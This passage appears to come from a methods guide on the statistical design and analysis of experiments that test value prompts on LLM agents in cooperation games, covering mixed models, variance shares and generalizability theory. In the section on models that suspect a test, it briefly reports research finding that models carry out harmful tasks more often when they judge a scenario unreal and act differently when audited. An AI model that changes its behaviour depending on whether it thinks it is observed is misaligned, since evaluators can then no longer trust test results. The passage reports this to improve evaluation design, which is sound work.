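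Psychologists call ignoring this kind of variation the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found it in GSM-Symbolic, a well-known test of mathematical reasoning. The test contains 50 variants of each of 100 school maths problems, with new names and numbers, and the original study reported that 25 models did worse on the variants. When Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models and treated answers to variants of the same problem as related, only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers, which explained half of these cases. Wordings of a value prompt can also differ in unintended ways, so they should match in length, reading difficulty and how plainly they hint at an action.

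Experimenters make a similar error when they collect only one answer per prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that chance variation between answers then looks like an effect of the prompt.

### Several task stories

If the experiment uses only one task story, an effect of the prosocial prompt could be specific to that story. This is a serious risk because Wang and colleagues found that stories affected behaviour far more than personas did. The experimenters could present the same game as an abstract exchange of points, as two firms deciding whether to honour a supply agreement, and as two villages sharing a well.

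Running the full design in all three stories would take 28,080 matches. The experiment could instead keep the total at 9,360 by playing ten of each cell's 30 matches in each story. Each story would get fewer matches, but the average effect would be estimated from three stories instead of one. Hardy and colleagues found a large benefit from the same approach when ranking models on agent benchmarks. For the same total number of tasks, they projected a ranking reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, of about 0.44 with a single benchmark and 0.75 with tasks spread over nine.

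Three stories can reveal that an effect depends heavily on the story, but they are too few to show that it would hold in most other stories.

### One score per match

The ten moves an agent makes in a ten-round match are not independent. If it defects in round 2 and its opponent retaliates, the remaining rounds may all have the same outcome. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard formula for the resulting loss of information, called the design effect: 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of observations in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten rounds and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 300 rounds in a cell then carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and treating all 300 as independent produces intervals less than half as wide as they should be.

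The two players' choices in a match also depend on each other. When two copies meet, one player's defection can trigger the other's, so counting the players separately would turn 30 matches into 60 observations without adding much information. The experimenters should average the two players' cooperation rates and record one score per match.

Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, uses the term "pseudoreplication" for the error of treating related responses as independent, and notes that the right unit of analysis depends on the claim. The experimenters can treat matches as independent units when estimating how a prompt affects one particular model, but for a claim about models in general they have only six units, the models themselves, however many matches each one plays.

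Treating related questions as independent can make the standard error much too small. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when every question was treated as independent, but 1.34 points, about three times as large, when the calculation allowed for correlation between answers to questions about the same passage.

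### When every model plays every other

In a tournament where each model plays all the others, six models form 15 pairs, and each model appears in five of them. If one model is unusually forgiving, all five of its pairs will cooperate more, so the 15 results are not independent. The analysis therefore needs a term for each player's model as well as one for the pair. Experimenters who estimate uncertainty by resampling should draw whole models, along with all their matches, but with six models even that gives only a rough estimate.

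Tournaments also grow quickly as agents are added. Six models with 13 prompt conditions make 78 agents, which form 3,081 pairs if each agent also plays a copy of itself. At 30 runs per pair, that is 92,430 matches, almost ten times as many as in the main design. Fixed opponents avoid both problems, because a program such as tit-for-tat follows the same rule against every model. A small tournament with one wording of each value could follow as a separate experiment.

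### Why more runs cannot replace more models

Suppose the prosocial prompt raises cooperation by 20 points on average, but its true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 20 points. On some models it does almost nothing, and on others it adds 40 points. The experimenters average the effects measured on the six models. Even if they knew each model's effect exactly, the standard error of the average would be 20/√6, or 8.2 points. With six models, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors on each side, so the result is 20 ± 21 points, a range that includes zero.

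Variation between runs also adds a small error. If scores in the same cell have a standard deviation of 30 points from match to match, the intervals are as follows.

| Models | 3 runs per cell | 30 runs per cell | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | ±22.3 | ±21.1 | ±21.0 |
| 12 | ±13.5 | ±12.8 | ±12.7 |
| 20 | ±9.9 | ±9.4 | ±9.4 |

Twelve models with three runs per cell would take 1,872 matches, a fifth as many as the main design's six models with 30 runs per cell, and would estimate the average much more precisely. The calculation leaves out variation between wordings and stories, which would widen every interval. It also assumes that the models resemble a random sample of those the claim is about. Models from the same company may respond alike, and six models would then provide less information than six independent ones.

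Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit in real data. They analysed about 31,000 attempts at agent tasks, in which each model worked through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its replies into actions. Few scaffolds had been tried with each model, so even infinitely many more tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. Rankings of model and scaffold combinations were already reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99, while the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Similarly, the results of a value-prompt experiment that uses one scaffold apply only to models working through that scaffold.

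The 30 runs are still useful for describing each model. With the same assumptions, they measure the prompt's effect on a single model, averaged over opponents and wordings, to within about 4 points, compared with 14 points for three runs. They also make rare behaviour easier to catch. If one match in ten collapses into mutual defection, the chance of missing it is 73% with three runs and 4% with 30.

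With six models, experimenters can make precise claims about those six but only a tentative one about models in general. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction for benchmark questions. A score can describe performance on the fixed set of questions or on the population they represent, and claims about the population need wider intervals.

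### Did the agent understand?

An agent may ignore a value because it misread the prompt, or defect because it misread the payoffs. Experimenters can check for both misreadings, but they should do so in conversations separate from the game, because a questionnaire in the same conversation can influence play.

Researchers can check a value prompt by giving it to the model and asking what such a person would do in a situation unlike the game, such as finding a neighbour's lost parcel. If the model gives the same answer under both value prompts, it probably hasn't distinguished between them. Passing this test shows only that the model interpreted the description correctly. Lin warns that asking how a highly conscientious person would organize a week mostly measures the ability to follow instructions.

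Experimenters can check whether a model understands the rules by asking how many points each player gets for each pair of moves, what happened two rounds ago in a sample history, and whether the next round is certain. A model that fails should stay in the results, labelled as having failed, because dropping it after seeing how it played would let experimenters choose the result, and because a developer might well deploy a model that misreads payoffs.

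A pilot can also reveal prompts so strong that the model behaves the same way whatever the other party does. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether models return favours. With a persona that valued harmony, the model agreed to a costly request 100% of the time, and with a sceptical persona it almost never agreed, whether or not the other party had done it a favour first. Similarly, if the self-interested prompt leads to defection in every round against every opponent, the experiment cannot show how self-interested agents respond to different partners. A milder wording could allow such differences to appear.

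### Unreadable answers and refusals

The program that runs the game has to turn each reply into a move. Some replies will contain both moves, neither move, or a long discussion that ends before the choice. The experimenters need a rule for these cases before they start, such as repeating the request once and, if the second reply is also unreadable, ending the match and recording it as invalid. They shouldn't count an unreadable reply as a defection, because a model that formats its answers badly would then look selfish.

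Formatting can also affect which models a study includes. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure* (2026) began with seven models and dropped three after a pilot, because they didn't follow the task or their answers were too hard to process. Such exclusions can be reasonable, but the results then apply only to models that answer in the requested format.

Experiments should record refusals separately from formatting errors. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to divide points between members of arbitrary groups, and it sometimes replied that it was sorry but couldn't comply. The program first recorded these replies as formatting errors because they contained curly apostrophes, while its list of refusal phrases used straight ones. After Bose corrected this, the refusals became the main finding. In one version of the task, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona,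 but 2.5% and 1.9% of the time with two different personas.

Such differences can distort a comparison between prompts. Suppose an agent refuses in 20% of matches under one prompt and cooperates in 60% of the rest. Its cooperation rate over all matches could be from 48%, if it would have defected in every match it refused, to 68%, if it would have cooperated in all of them. The experimenters should report both limits. If the prompt's effect appears at both limits, the refusals can't explain it.

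### Sampling settings and model versions

Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to zero makes the runs more alike but can badly distort the measured effect of a prompt. For example, a model that answers with a single word and cooperates 55% of the time at its usual temperature will cooperate every time at zero, because it always chooses the likelier word. A prompt that raised its usual rate from 55% to 95% would then seem to have no effect, while one that raised it from 45% to 55% would seem to make a model that never cooperates always cooperate.

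For this reason, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of the paper's examples, doing so triples the part of the variance that repeated answers can't remove. Experimenters should use the temperature the agent would have in deployment, or test several. Bose tested only a temperature of 0.7 and lists this as a limitation.

Even at temperature zero, the same request can produce different replies, and providers can change a model without renaming it. Lin cites research that found GPT-4's performance changed substantially between March and June 2023. If the experimenters ran all the prosocial matches one week and all the self-interested ones the next, a model update between them could be mistaken for an effect of the value prompts. Running the conditions in random order spreads any such change across all of them. Repeating a small set of matches at the start and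 end would help detect it.

Some software saves replies and reuses them for identical requests. Many of a cell's matches open with the same request, so many first moves could be copies of a single reply. Lin reports that the major providers don't reuse replies this way but that researchers' own software may, so the experimenters should turn this feature off.

### Famous experiments

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, and a model may reproduce what it has read about the game. Bose designed a study to detect this in classic psychology experiments. Bose either named each experiment in the system prompt or presented it as a routine task, and used either the textbook content or invented content with the same structure. Bose crossed these four combinations with no persona, an agreeable persona and a disagreeable one.

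The clearest result came from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people hear several others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. About a third of people go along with the group. Without a persona, gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials in the textbook version and 39.2% in the invented one, sometimes stating the correct answer before giving the wrong one. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

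A persona's effect could depend on whether the material was familiar. When the experiment was named and the model had an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but 3.8% of invented ones. For gpt-oss-120B the figures were 96.7% and 85.8%. Testing only the textbook version would have hidden that the persona's effect on Llama almost vanished with new content. Part of that drop may have another cause, since the Llama models made more mistakes on the invented task even without group pressure.

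A familiar problem doesn't always produce a larger effect than an invented one. People tend to choose a sure option when outcomes are described as gains, but a gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. On a scale where the human effect is about 0.50, gpt-oss-120B scored 0.02 when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the model scored 0.62 on the textbook problem and 0.79 on an invented one. The model can't have been repeating a memorised figure for the invented problem, though it may have learned what kind of result such experiments produce. The comparison is tentative because there was only one problem of each kind.

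The same approach would work for the value-prompt experiment. A follow-up could vary whether the system prompt names the prisoner's dilemma and whether the payoffs are the textbook 5, 3, 1 and 0 or 27, 19, 11 and 7. The second set is the first multiplied by 4 with 7 added, so the incentives are the same. Testing these four versions with three prompts (one wording of each of the two values, plus the neutral text), six models, a tit-for-tat opponent and 30 runs of each combination would take 2,160 matches. If the prosocial prompt has a similar effect in all four versions, knowledge of the textbook game is unlikely to explain that effect.

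Bose's label may have acted as an instruction, since naming a conformity experiment suggests conforming. The study did not test whether a model behaves the same way when it recognizes an experiment without being told its name. Experimenters can ask the model afterwards, in a new conversation, what the task resembles. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends an earlier study of how groups of models settle on a convention. It accepts that models recognize the coordination game used in that study, but argues that this recognition doesn't explain how the whole group reached agreement. The researchers had avoided the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject it, because most models they informally asked in 2024 claimed to base their choices on published research.

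### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being evaluated, even if it doesn't recognize the game. Bose summarizes research in which models refused more requests when they thought they were being audited and complied more when they thought the situation was hypothetical. They carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognized the prompt as unreal.

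An agent's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the comparison most when it varies between prompts. A system prompt about caring for others followed by a cooperation game looks more like a test than the same game after a paragraph about trains. An agent given the first prompt might therefore cooperate because it has inferred what the experimenters hope to see. Experimenters can use a program to search the agent's written reasoning for mentions of tests or experiments, and report how often these occur under each prompt. A low count doesn't prove that the agent suspected nothing, because its written reasoning may leave out things that affect its choice.

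If models suspect that the game is a test, a more realistic task is a better remedy than removing the matches in which they mention a test. The hospital's buyer could exchange emails with a supplier and record orders in a database, with choices that have the same payoff structure as the game. If the values affect the buyer's orders in the same way as its choices between K and M, suspicion of the abstract game is a less likely explanation for the result. Removing matches would not solve the problem because, if the prompt causes the suspicion, the remaining matches are not comparable across prompts, just as with refusals.

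### Choosing the analysis

The simplest sound analysis is to subtract each model's cooperation rate with the neutral text from its rate with the prosocial prompt, which gives six differences. This removes each model's usual level of cooperation, which may vary far more than the prompt's effect. Miller recommends the same kind of pairing when two models answer the same questions. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

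A hierarchical model, also called a mixed model, can use all the matches at once. (The word "model" here means a set of equations.) It treats each score as a sum:

score = average for this prompt and opponent + the model's usual level + the model's own response to the prompt + effect of the wording + effect of the story + chance

The third term is easy to leave out. *DEPART* (2026), a study of seven models in 54 languages, allowed each model to respond differently to the way its software splits up words, because opposite responses would otherwise cancel out in the average. Similarly, a value prompt that raises cooperation by 30 points on three models and lowers it by 30 on three others has an average effect of zero, even though it affects all six.

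Leaving out a term can also make the results look less precise than they are. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. The standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0157 when the analysis accounted for the subject but not the individual question, and 0.0130 when it accounted for both. When observations are grouped in two ways, such as by question and by biography, the analysis has to account for both. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collected answers to 116 survey questions, using up to 2,700 fictional biographies for each. After the analysis accounted for repeated questions and biographies, the large effects remained statistically significant but several small ones did not.

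Six models is a small sample for this method. Lin suggests at least 20 for stable estimates and regards results from fewer than five as essentially descriptive. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate can have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treated six models as a sample from a wider population and cautioned that its estimate of how much models differed was very imprecise. In the worked design, an estimated standard deviation of 20 points between the six models would have a 95% interval of about 12 to 49 points.

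Bayesian methods can help when data are scarce. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits hierarchical models to evaluation results, even with fewer than 20 observations per evaluation. The software pulls each estimate towards the average of its group, most strongly where there are few data, which reduces the risk of mistaking a lucky result for a large effect. The method requires an assumption about how much the language models are likely to differ. With only six language models, this assumption can affect the answer, so the experimenters should repeat the analysis with several different assumptions.

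Cooperation rates also pile up at 0% and 100%, where ordinary linear methods can mislead. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST publication behind the summary mentioned above, recommends generalized linear mixed models, which suit outcomes such as yes or no. The team could fit one to the individual moves, with a term for the match so that rounds from the same match aren't treated as independent. These models require more assumptions than simple averages but often give more precise estimates. For simpler comparisons, *evalci* (2026) offers standard methods in a Python package. NIST has also drafted general advice on running automated tests, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026.

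### Registering the plan and simulating it

The worked design allows hundreds of comparisons, and some will look like real effects by chance. Testing two value prompts on each of six models takes 12 tests. If no prompt had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level. In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and 3 did afterwards.

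Lin therefore recommends publishing a plan in advance that names a small number of main comparisons. Here there could be two, one for each value prompt. Each would measure the prompt's average effect relative to the neutral text, with equal weight for every model and opponent. The plan should state the expected direction of the effect for each opponent and the smallest effect that would matter, perhaps 10 points. For the 12 tests on individual models, the experimenters could use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. They should describe any other findings as exploratory. Prompts usually need some trial and error, so Lin suggests registering the plan for developing them first, then registering the final experiment once they are ready.

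Before paying to run the experiment, researchers can use a simulation to check whether its design can answer the question. They first use a pilot to roughly estimate how much scores vary across matches, wordings, stories and models. They then generate 9,360 artificial scores with a known effect, run the planned analysis, and repeat both steps at least 1,000 times. The share of repetitions that detect the effect is the design's statistical power. They should also repeat the simulation with the true effect set to zero and check that about 5% of repetitions produce a false positive.

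A direct calculation gives a rough estimate of how often the simple average of six differences would detect an effect. If the true average effect is 20 points and the standard deviation between models is also 20, six models with 30 runs per cell will detect the effect only about half the time. Twelve models will detect it about 84% of the time with three runs per cell and about 88% with 30. Variation between wordings and stories would lower all three figures, so a full simulation should include it. A team that can run 9,360 matches and wants to generalize would do better to use 18 models with ten runs per cell than six models with 30.

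### What to disclose

Readers can judge the experiment only if its authors publish at least the following:

- whether the claim concerns the six models tested or models in general, and which comparisons the authors planned in advance
- the full text of every prompt, story, rule and description of an opponent, including wordings they tried and abandoned
- the exact version of each model, the dates of the runs, the reasoning effort, the sampling settings and the software that ran the agent
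- the numbers of models, wordings, stories, matches and rounds, and how the analysis accounted for the connections between them
- the effect of each prompt on each model against each opponent, with an interval, along with the model's cooperation rate without a prompt
- the number of refusals, unreadable answers, repeated requests and excluded matches in every cell, and any models dropped after a pilot
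- the results of the checks on understanding, recognition of the game and suspicion of a test
- any departure from the registered plan, with the result of the original analysis beside the new one
- the code and the raw text of every reply, so that someone else can find the curly apostrophes

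## How is the share of variance computed, and what can distort it?

Suppose two models play a cooperation game under two prompts, for enough rounds that chance hardly affects the averages. The cooperation rates in the table are invented.

| | Prosocial prompt | Selfish prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Model B | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 75% | 35% | 55% |

Model A's average is 25 points above the overall average of 55%, and model B's is 25 points below. To measure how much variation is associated with the model, we square this distance for each of the four cells and add the results, which gives 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. This total is the model's sum of squares. The prompts' averages are each 20 points from 55%, so the prompt's sum of squares is 4 × 0.20² = 0.16.

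If the two effects added up, model A would cooperate 55 + 25 + 20 = 100% of the time with the prosocial prompt. It cooperates 90% of the time, 10 points less. The other three cells also differ from their predicted values by 10 points, so the interaction has a sum of squares of 4 × 0.10² = 0.04.

The three sums of squares total 0.45. Dividing each by the total gives 56% for the model, 36% for the prompt and 9% for the interaction, after rounding.

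Squaring exaggerates the difference between effects. Changing the prompt moves cooperation by 40 points on average and changing the model moves it by 50, so the prompt's effect is four fifths the size of the model's, but its share of variance is less than two thirds the size. Squaring also removes the direction of an effect. If the two columns were swapped, so that both models cooperated more with the selfish prompt, the shares would be the same.

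### The choice of prompts and models

Suppose a milder prompt replaces the selfish one, and under it model A cooperates 80% of the time and model B 30%. The sums of squares fall to 0.16 for the model, 0.04 for the prompt and 0.01 for the interaction. The model's share rises to 76% and the prompt's falls to 19%, even though the models and their responses to the prosocial prompt have not changed. A factor's share therefore depends partly on which models and prompts the experimenters chose.

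The choice of models has a similar effect. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), the model's share of the variation in how much agents commented was 10.2% when two models took part in each simulation and 31.7% when four did.

The share also depends on which outcome is measured and which prompts are compared. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts. The prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas the models gave. Four of the ten prompts were small edits of the basic prompt, such as added typing errors, and scored about the same as it did. With only those four, the share for originality would have been much smaller.

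These calculations are simplest if every model receives every prompt equally often. Otherwise the factors overlap, and their shares depend on which one the analysis considers first. In the two-model simulations of *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, the model explained 10.2% of the variance when analysed alone, but added only 6.0% once the analysis had accounted for the persona and the run.

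### Single decisions, matches or averages

The first table contains averages, but an analyst could instead use single decisions, scored 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Decisions within a cell can then differ. Model B cooperates 60% of the time with the prosocial prompt, so its decisions in that cell have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The other cells have variances of 0.09, 0.21 and 0, and the average of all four is 0.135.

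To put the other effects on the same scale, we divide their sums of squares by four, the number of cells, which gives 0.0625 for the model, 0.04 for the prompt and 0.01 for the interaction. The total is now 0.2475, more than half of which is variation within cells. Analysing whole matches gives results in between, because averaging ten rounds removes some of the chance variation, though less if the rounds are correlated.

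| Unit of analysis | Model | Prompt | Interaction | Within cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision | 25% | 16% | 4% | 55% |
| Ten-round match, correlation of 0.5 between rounds | 33% | 21% | 5% | 40% |
| Ten-round match, independent rounds | 50% | 32% | 8% | 11% |
| Cell average | 56% | 36% | 9% | – |

All four rows describe the same behaviour. The ratio of the model's share to the prompt's is the same in each, so it depends less on the choice of unit than either share does. Wang and colleagues, for instance, averaged three runs before computing their shares. Using single runs would probably have lowered both the story's and the persona's shares but changed the ratio between them much less.

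*A Variance Explanation Paradox* (Abelson, 1985) uses baseball to show how misleading a small share of variance can be. Professional batters get a hit in about 27% of their attempts, and their true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. The variance between players is 0.025² = 0.000625, and the total variance of a single attempt is 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.197, so skill accounts for about 0.3% of the variance in whether a player gets a hit in a given attempt. When Abelson asked psychologists at Yale to guess this figure, the median of 61 answers was 25%.

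Their intuition was reasonable for a whole season. Over 500 independent attempts, most of the chance variation averages out, and skill accounts for about 61% of the variance by the same formula. Similarly, a prompt that accounts for 1% of the variance in single offers could matter a great deal to a hospital whose buyer makes thousands of them. The share for a single decision is the relevant figure when an agent makes only one, irreversible decision.

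### η², partial η² and ω²

Researchers compute the share of variance with at least three formulas. The table uses each one to calculate the prompt's share in the worked example, assuming ten decisions per cell and cooperative counts that match the percentages exactly (9, 7, 6 and 0). SS is the sum of squares, and error is the variation within cells.

| Measure | Formula | Prompt's value |
|---|---|---|
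| η² | SS of prompt / total SS | 1.6 / 9.9 = 16% |
| Partial η² | SS of prompt / (SS of prompt + SS of error) | 1.6 / (1.6 + 5.4) = 23% |
| ω² (omega squared) | (SS of prompt − df × MS of error) / (total SS + MS of error) | (1.6 − 0.15) / (9.9 + 0.15) = 14% |

In the last row, df is the number of prompts minus one. MS, the mean square, is the error's sum of squares divided by the error's degrees of freedom, or 5.4 / 36 = 0.15.

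η² is useful for comparing factors within one experiment. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns against comparing it between studies, because the total grows whenever experimenters vary something else. If the team also played the game in three task stories with very different cooperation rates, the prompt's η² would fall even if the prompt worked equally well in all three.

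Partial η² avoids this by leaving the other factors out of the denominator. But each factor then has a different denominator, so the values aren't shares of a single total. With only the four cell averages, an analyst can't measure variation within cells, so the usual analysis treats the interaction as error. Partial η² is then 0.25 / 0.29, or 86%, for the model and 0.16 / 0.20, or 80%, for the prompt, which add up to 166%. It is easy to mistake these values for shares of the variance, since common statistics software reports partial η² and, according to Lakens, most researchers copy what it gives them.

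Partial η² also changes when the same participants, or the same test questions, appear in both conditions. In Lakens's example, two films each receive ten ratings. Partial η² is 0.26 if different people rated each film, but 0.71 if the same ten people rated both, because the analysis can then remove each person's general tendency to rate films highly. Generalized η², a variant, is 0.26 in both cases, so it is better for comparing studies with different designs.

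Both η² and partial η² are too high on average, because chance alone makes group averages differ. Suppose ten personas have no effect and each gets three runs. With normally distributed scores, the average η² for persona would be 9/29, or 31%. If the same 30 runs were split between two prompts that also had no effect, the average η² for prompt would be 1/29, or 3%. A small experiment can therefore make the factor with more levels look more important than it is. With 30 runs for each of the ten personas, the average η² for persona falls to 3%.

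ω² subtracts the amount that chance would be expected to produce. Kroes and Finley (2025), in *Demystifying Omega Squared*, blame its rarity partly on a lack of clear guidance, and advise researchers to report whichever formula they used. ω² can be negative, when a factor accounts for less than chance would on average. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026), which chose ω² because its sample was small, replaces negative values with zero. That is easier to read but brings back a little of the upward bias. Liu (2022) instead estimates the bias in η² by repeatedly resampling the data, which requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

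None of these corrections can make up for an odd choice of prompts. ω² is a better estimate of the share of variance for the levels in the experiment, but a different set of levels would still have a different share.

### Clark's nouns and verbs

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for drawing conclusions about all words from the few they had tested. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell the argument as a thought experiment. People do equally well on some task with nouns and with verbs, but one researcher believes they do better with nouns and another believes they do better with verbs. Each tests people on a random selection of nouns and verbs, and finds a significant result in favour of their own theory.

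This can happen because words vary in difficulty, and one researcher happened to draw easy nouns while the other drew easy verbs. Both results are true of the words tested. If the researchers recruited more people, they would become more certain about those words but learn nothing about the rest of the language.

The same thing can happen with value prompts. Suppose a prosocial and a self-interested prompt have the same effect when averaged over all possible wordings, but the effects of single wordings have a standard deviation of 10 points. A team compares one wording of each, and scores vary between matches with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the team ignores the variation between wordings, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time will give them 35% of the time with 30 matches per prompt, 74% with 300 and 91% with 3,000.

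Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated psychology experiments and found that, in extreme cases, false positives were at least ten times as common as intended. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar problem in simulated evaluations of language models, where the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of test questions grew.

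Ball and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which is now an old model, by asking how many times "mango" appeared in a list of mangoes and peaches. With 15 items, GPT-4 was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% when the list came first. Each figure is based on 500 attempts, so chance would normally move it by only 3 or 4 points. With 20 items, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 29.6% when the words in the list were changed from mangoes and peaches to airedales and aspidistras. A current model may count perfectly, but the experiment shows why intuition about which changes are harmless is a poor guide to what to hold constant.

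### Fixed and random effects

Statisticians treat a factor as fixed if the claim is only about the levels tested, and as random if those levels represent a larger population. A company choosing between two models can treat the model as fixed. A researcher who writes that "language models follow value prompts" should treat it as random, because the claim is about a population of models. Clark complained that researchers analysed words as fixed and then wrote about them as if they were random.

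A mixed model represents each score as a sum of effects and can include both kinds. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* uses a simple version with four random terms: the language model, the prompt, the interaction between them, and chance. The analysis estimates a variance for each term, called a variance component. Each term's share is its variance component divided by the sum of all four.

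Treating factors as random changes the shares, even for the same data. In the first table, the difference between the two models' averages depends partly on which two prompts the experimenters used. If the prompts are a sample, the analysis has to remove that part. The main effects and the interaction each have one degree of freedom, so their mean squares equal their sums of squares. The model's component is (0.25 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.105, dividing by the number of prompts, and the prompt's is (0.16 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.06. The interaction's component is 0.04. The shares become 51% for the model, 29% for the prompt and 20% for the interaction, whose share has more than doubled.

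Studies differ in which factors they treat as random. Messing treats prompt wordings and test questions as random but models as fixed, because researchers usually choose their models deliberately and don't want to generalize to others. That approach suits a benchmark comparing named products, but not a claim that value prompts work on untested models.

Labelling a factor random doesn't make its levels a good sample. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three kinds of prompt, including one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, as a sample from a wider set of common strategies. But three is very few, and they were hand-picked. A claim extends to untested prompts or models only if the tested ones resemble them, there are enough tested ones to show how much they vary, and the error estimate includes that variation. *The generalizability crisis* argues that psychologists routinely account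 for variation among the people they study but seldom for variation among their stimuli, tasks or research sites, and so draw much broader conclusions than their statistics support.

Testing only four personas gives a very imprecise estimate of how much personas vary. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, used four personas and found that persona accounted for 3.1% of the variance on the main score. Even if each persona's average were known exactly, the usual formula for a variance estimated from four values would give a 95% interval for that share of about 1% to 31%.

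The 3.1% is also a share of the random variation only. Fixed effects accounted for 42.8% of all variance, so character's share of the total was about 1.8%. Under the plan registered before the study, character would count as negligible only if the standard deviation between characters was below 15% of the residual standard deviation. It was 19.8%, so *CoMPASS* reports character as a minor source of variation and doesn't claim that results are the same for every character.

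### Generalizability theory

Psychologists developed generalizability theory to measure how far a test score depends on the particular questions, raters and occasions involved. The first step, a G-study, estimates the variance components from an experiment that crosses these factors. The second, a D-study, uses those components to predict how precise other designs would be.

For the average cooperation of one model, a simple version of the second step is:

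error variance = variance between wordings / number of wordings + variance between matches / total number of matches

With the standard deviations used above, 10 points between wordings and 30 between matches, a team that runs 30 matches with one wording gets an error variance of 100/1 + 900/30 = 130, or a standard error of 11.4 points. Splitting the same 30 matches evenly across three wordings reduces the standard error to 8.0 points, and splitting them across ten reduces it to 6.3.

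Messing applied the theory to a safety test in which three models judged whether other models' replies were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the judging prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one of each. Using five wordings and eight repetitions with the same three judges would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

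The share due to chance also depends on whether the denominator is the variance of single judgements or the variance of their average. Repeating the same request produced a lot of variation in single judgements, but this mostly averaged out and accounted for under 0.5% of the variance in the average. A report that gives only "the share due to chance" could mean either.

### Yes-or-no outcomes and ceilings

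Even the exact probabilities in every cell of the first table would account for only 45% of the variance in single decisions. The rest arises because any yes-or-no event is unpredictable unless its probability is 0 or 1. James Hanley, a biostatistician, made this point in a 1986 reply to Abelson, arguing that the baseball result is surprising only if we expect such events to behave like measurements on a continuous scale. A prompt that raises cooperation from 45% to 55% accounts for 1% of the variance in single decisions, even though it changes one decision in ten.

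With yes-or-no data, whether prompt and model interact can also depend on the scale. Many analyses use odds, the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting. A prompt that doubles the odds raises one model's cooperation rate from 50% to 67% and another's from 90% to 95%. This is an interaction in percentage points, because the effect is more than three times as large on the first model, but not in odds, which double for both.

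Generalized linear mixed models, which Długosz and colleagues describe as part of psychologists' response to Clark, usually work with the logarithm of the odds, which can noticeably change a share of variance. When Messing analysed answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, prompt wording and its interactions accounted for 2.7% of the variance on the ordinary scale and 6.1% on the log-odds scale. Model B's rate of 0% in the first table would be a problem for this method because the logarithm of zero is not finite. The analysts would have to use a method that pulls extreme estimates towards the average, and report doing so.

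When most scores are near the ceiling, the variance shares describe only a few cases. In Messing's safety data, the judges rated 94% of replies safe, and most of the variation came from borderline replies on which they disagreed, so the large share for the choice of judge mostly reflects those replies. A ceiling can also create an interaction between model and prompt, because a model that already cooperates almost every time can't improve much under a prompt that makes other models cooperate more.

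### How certain is a share?

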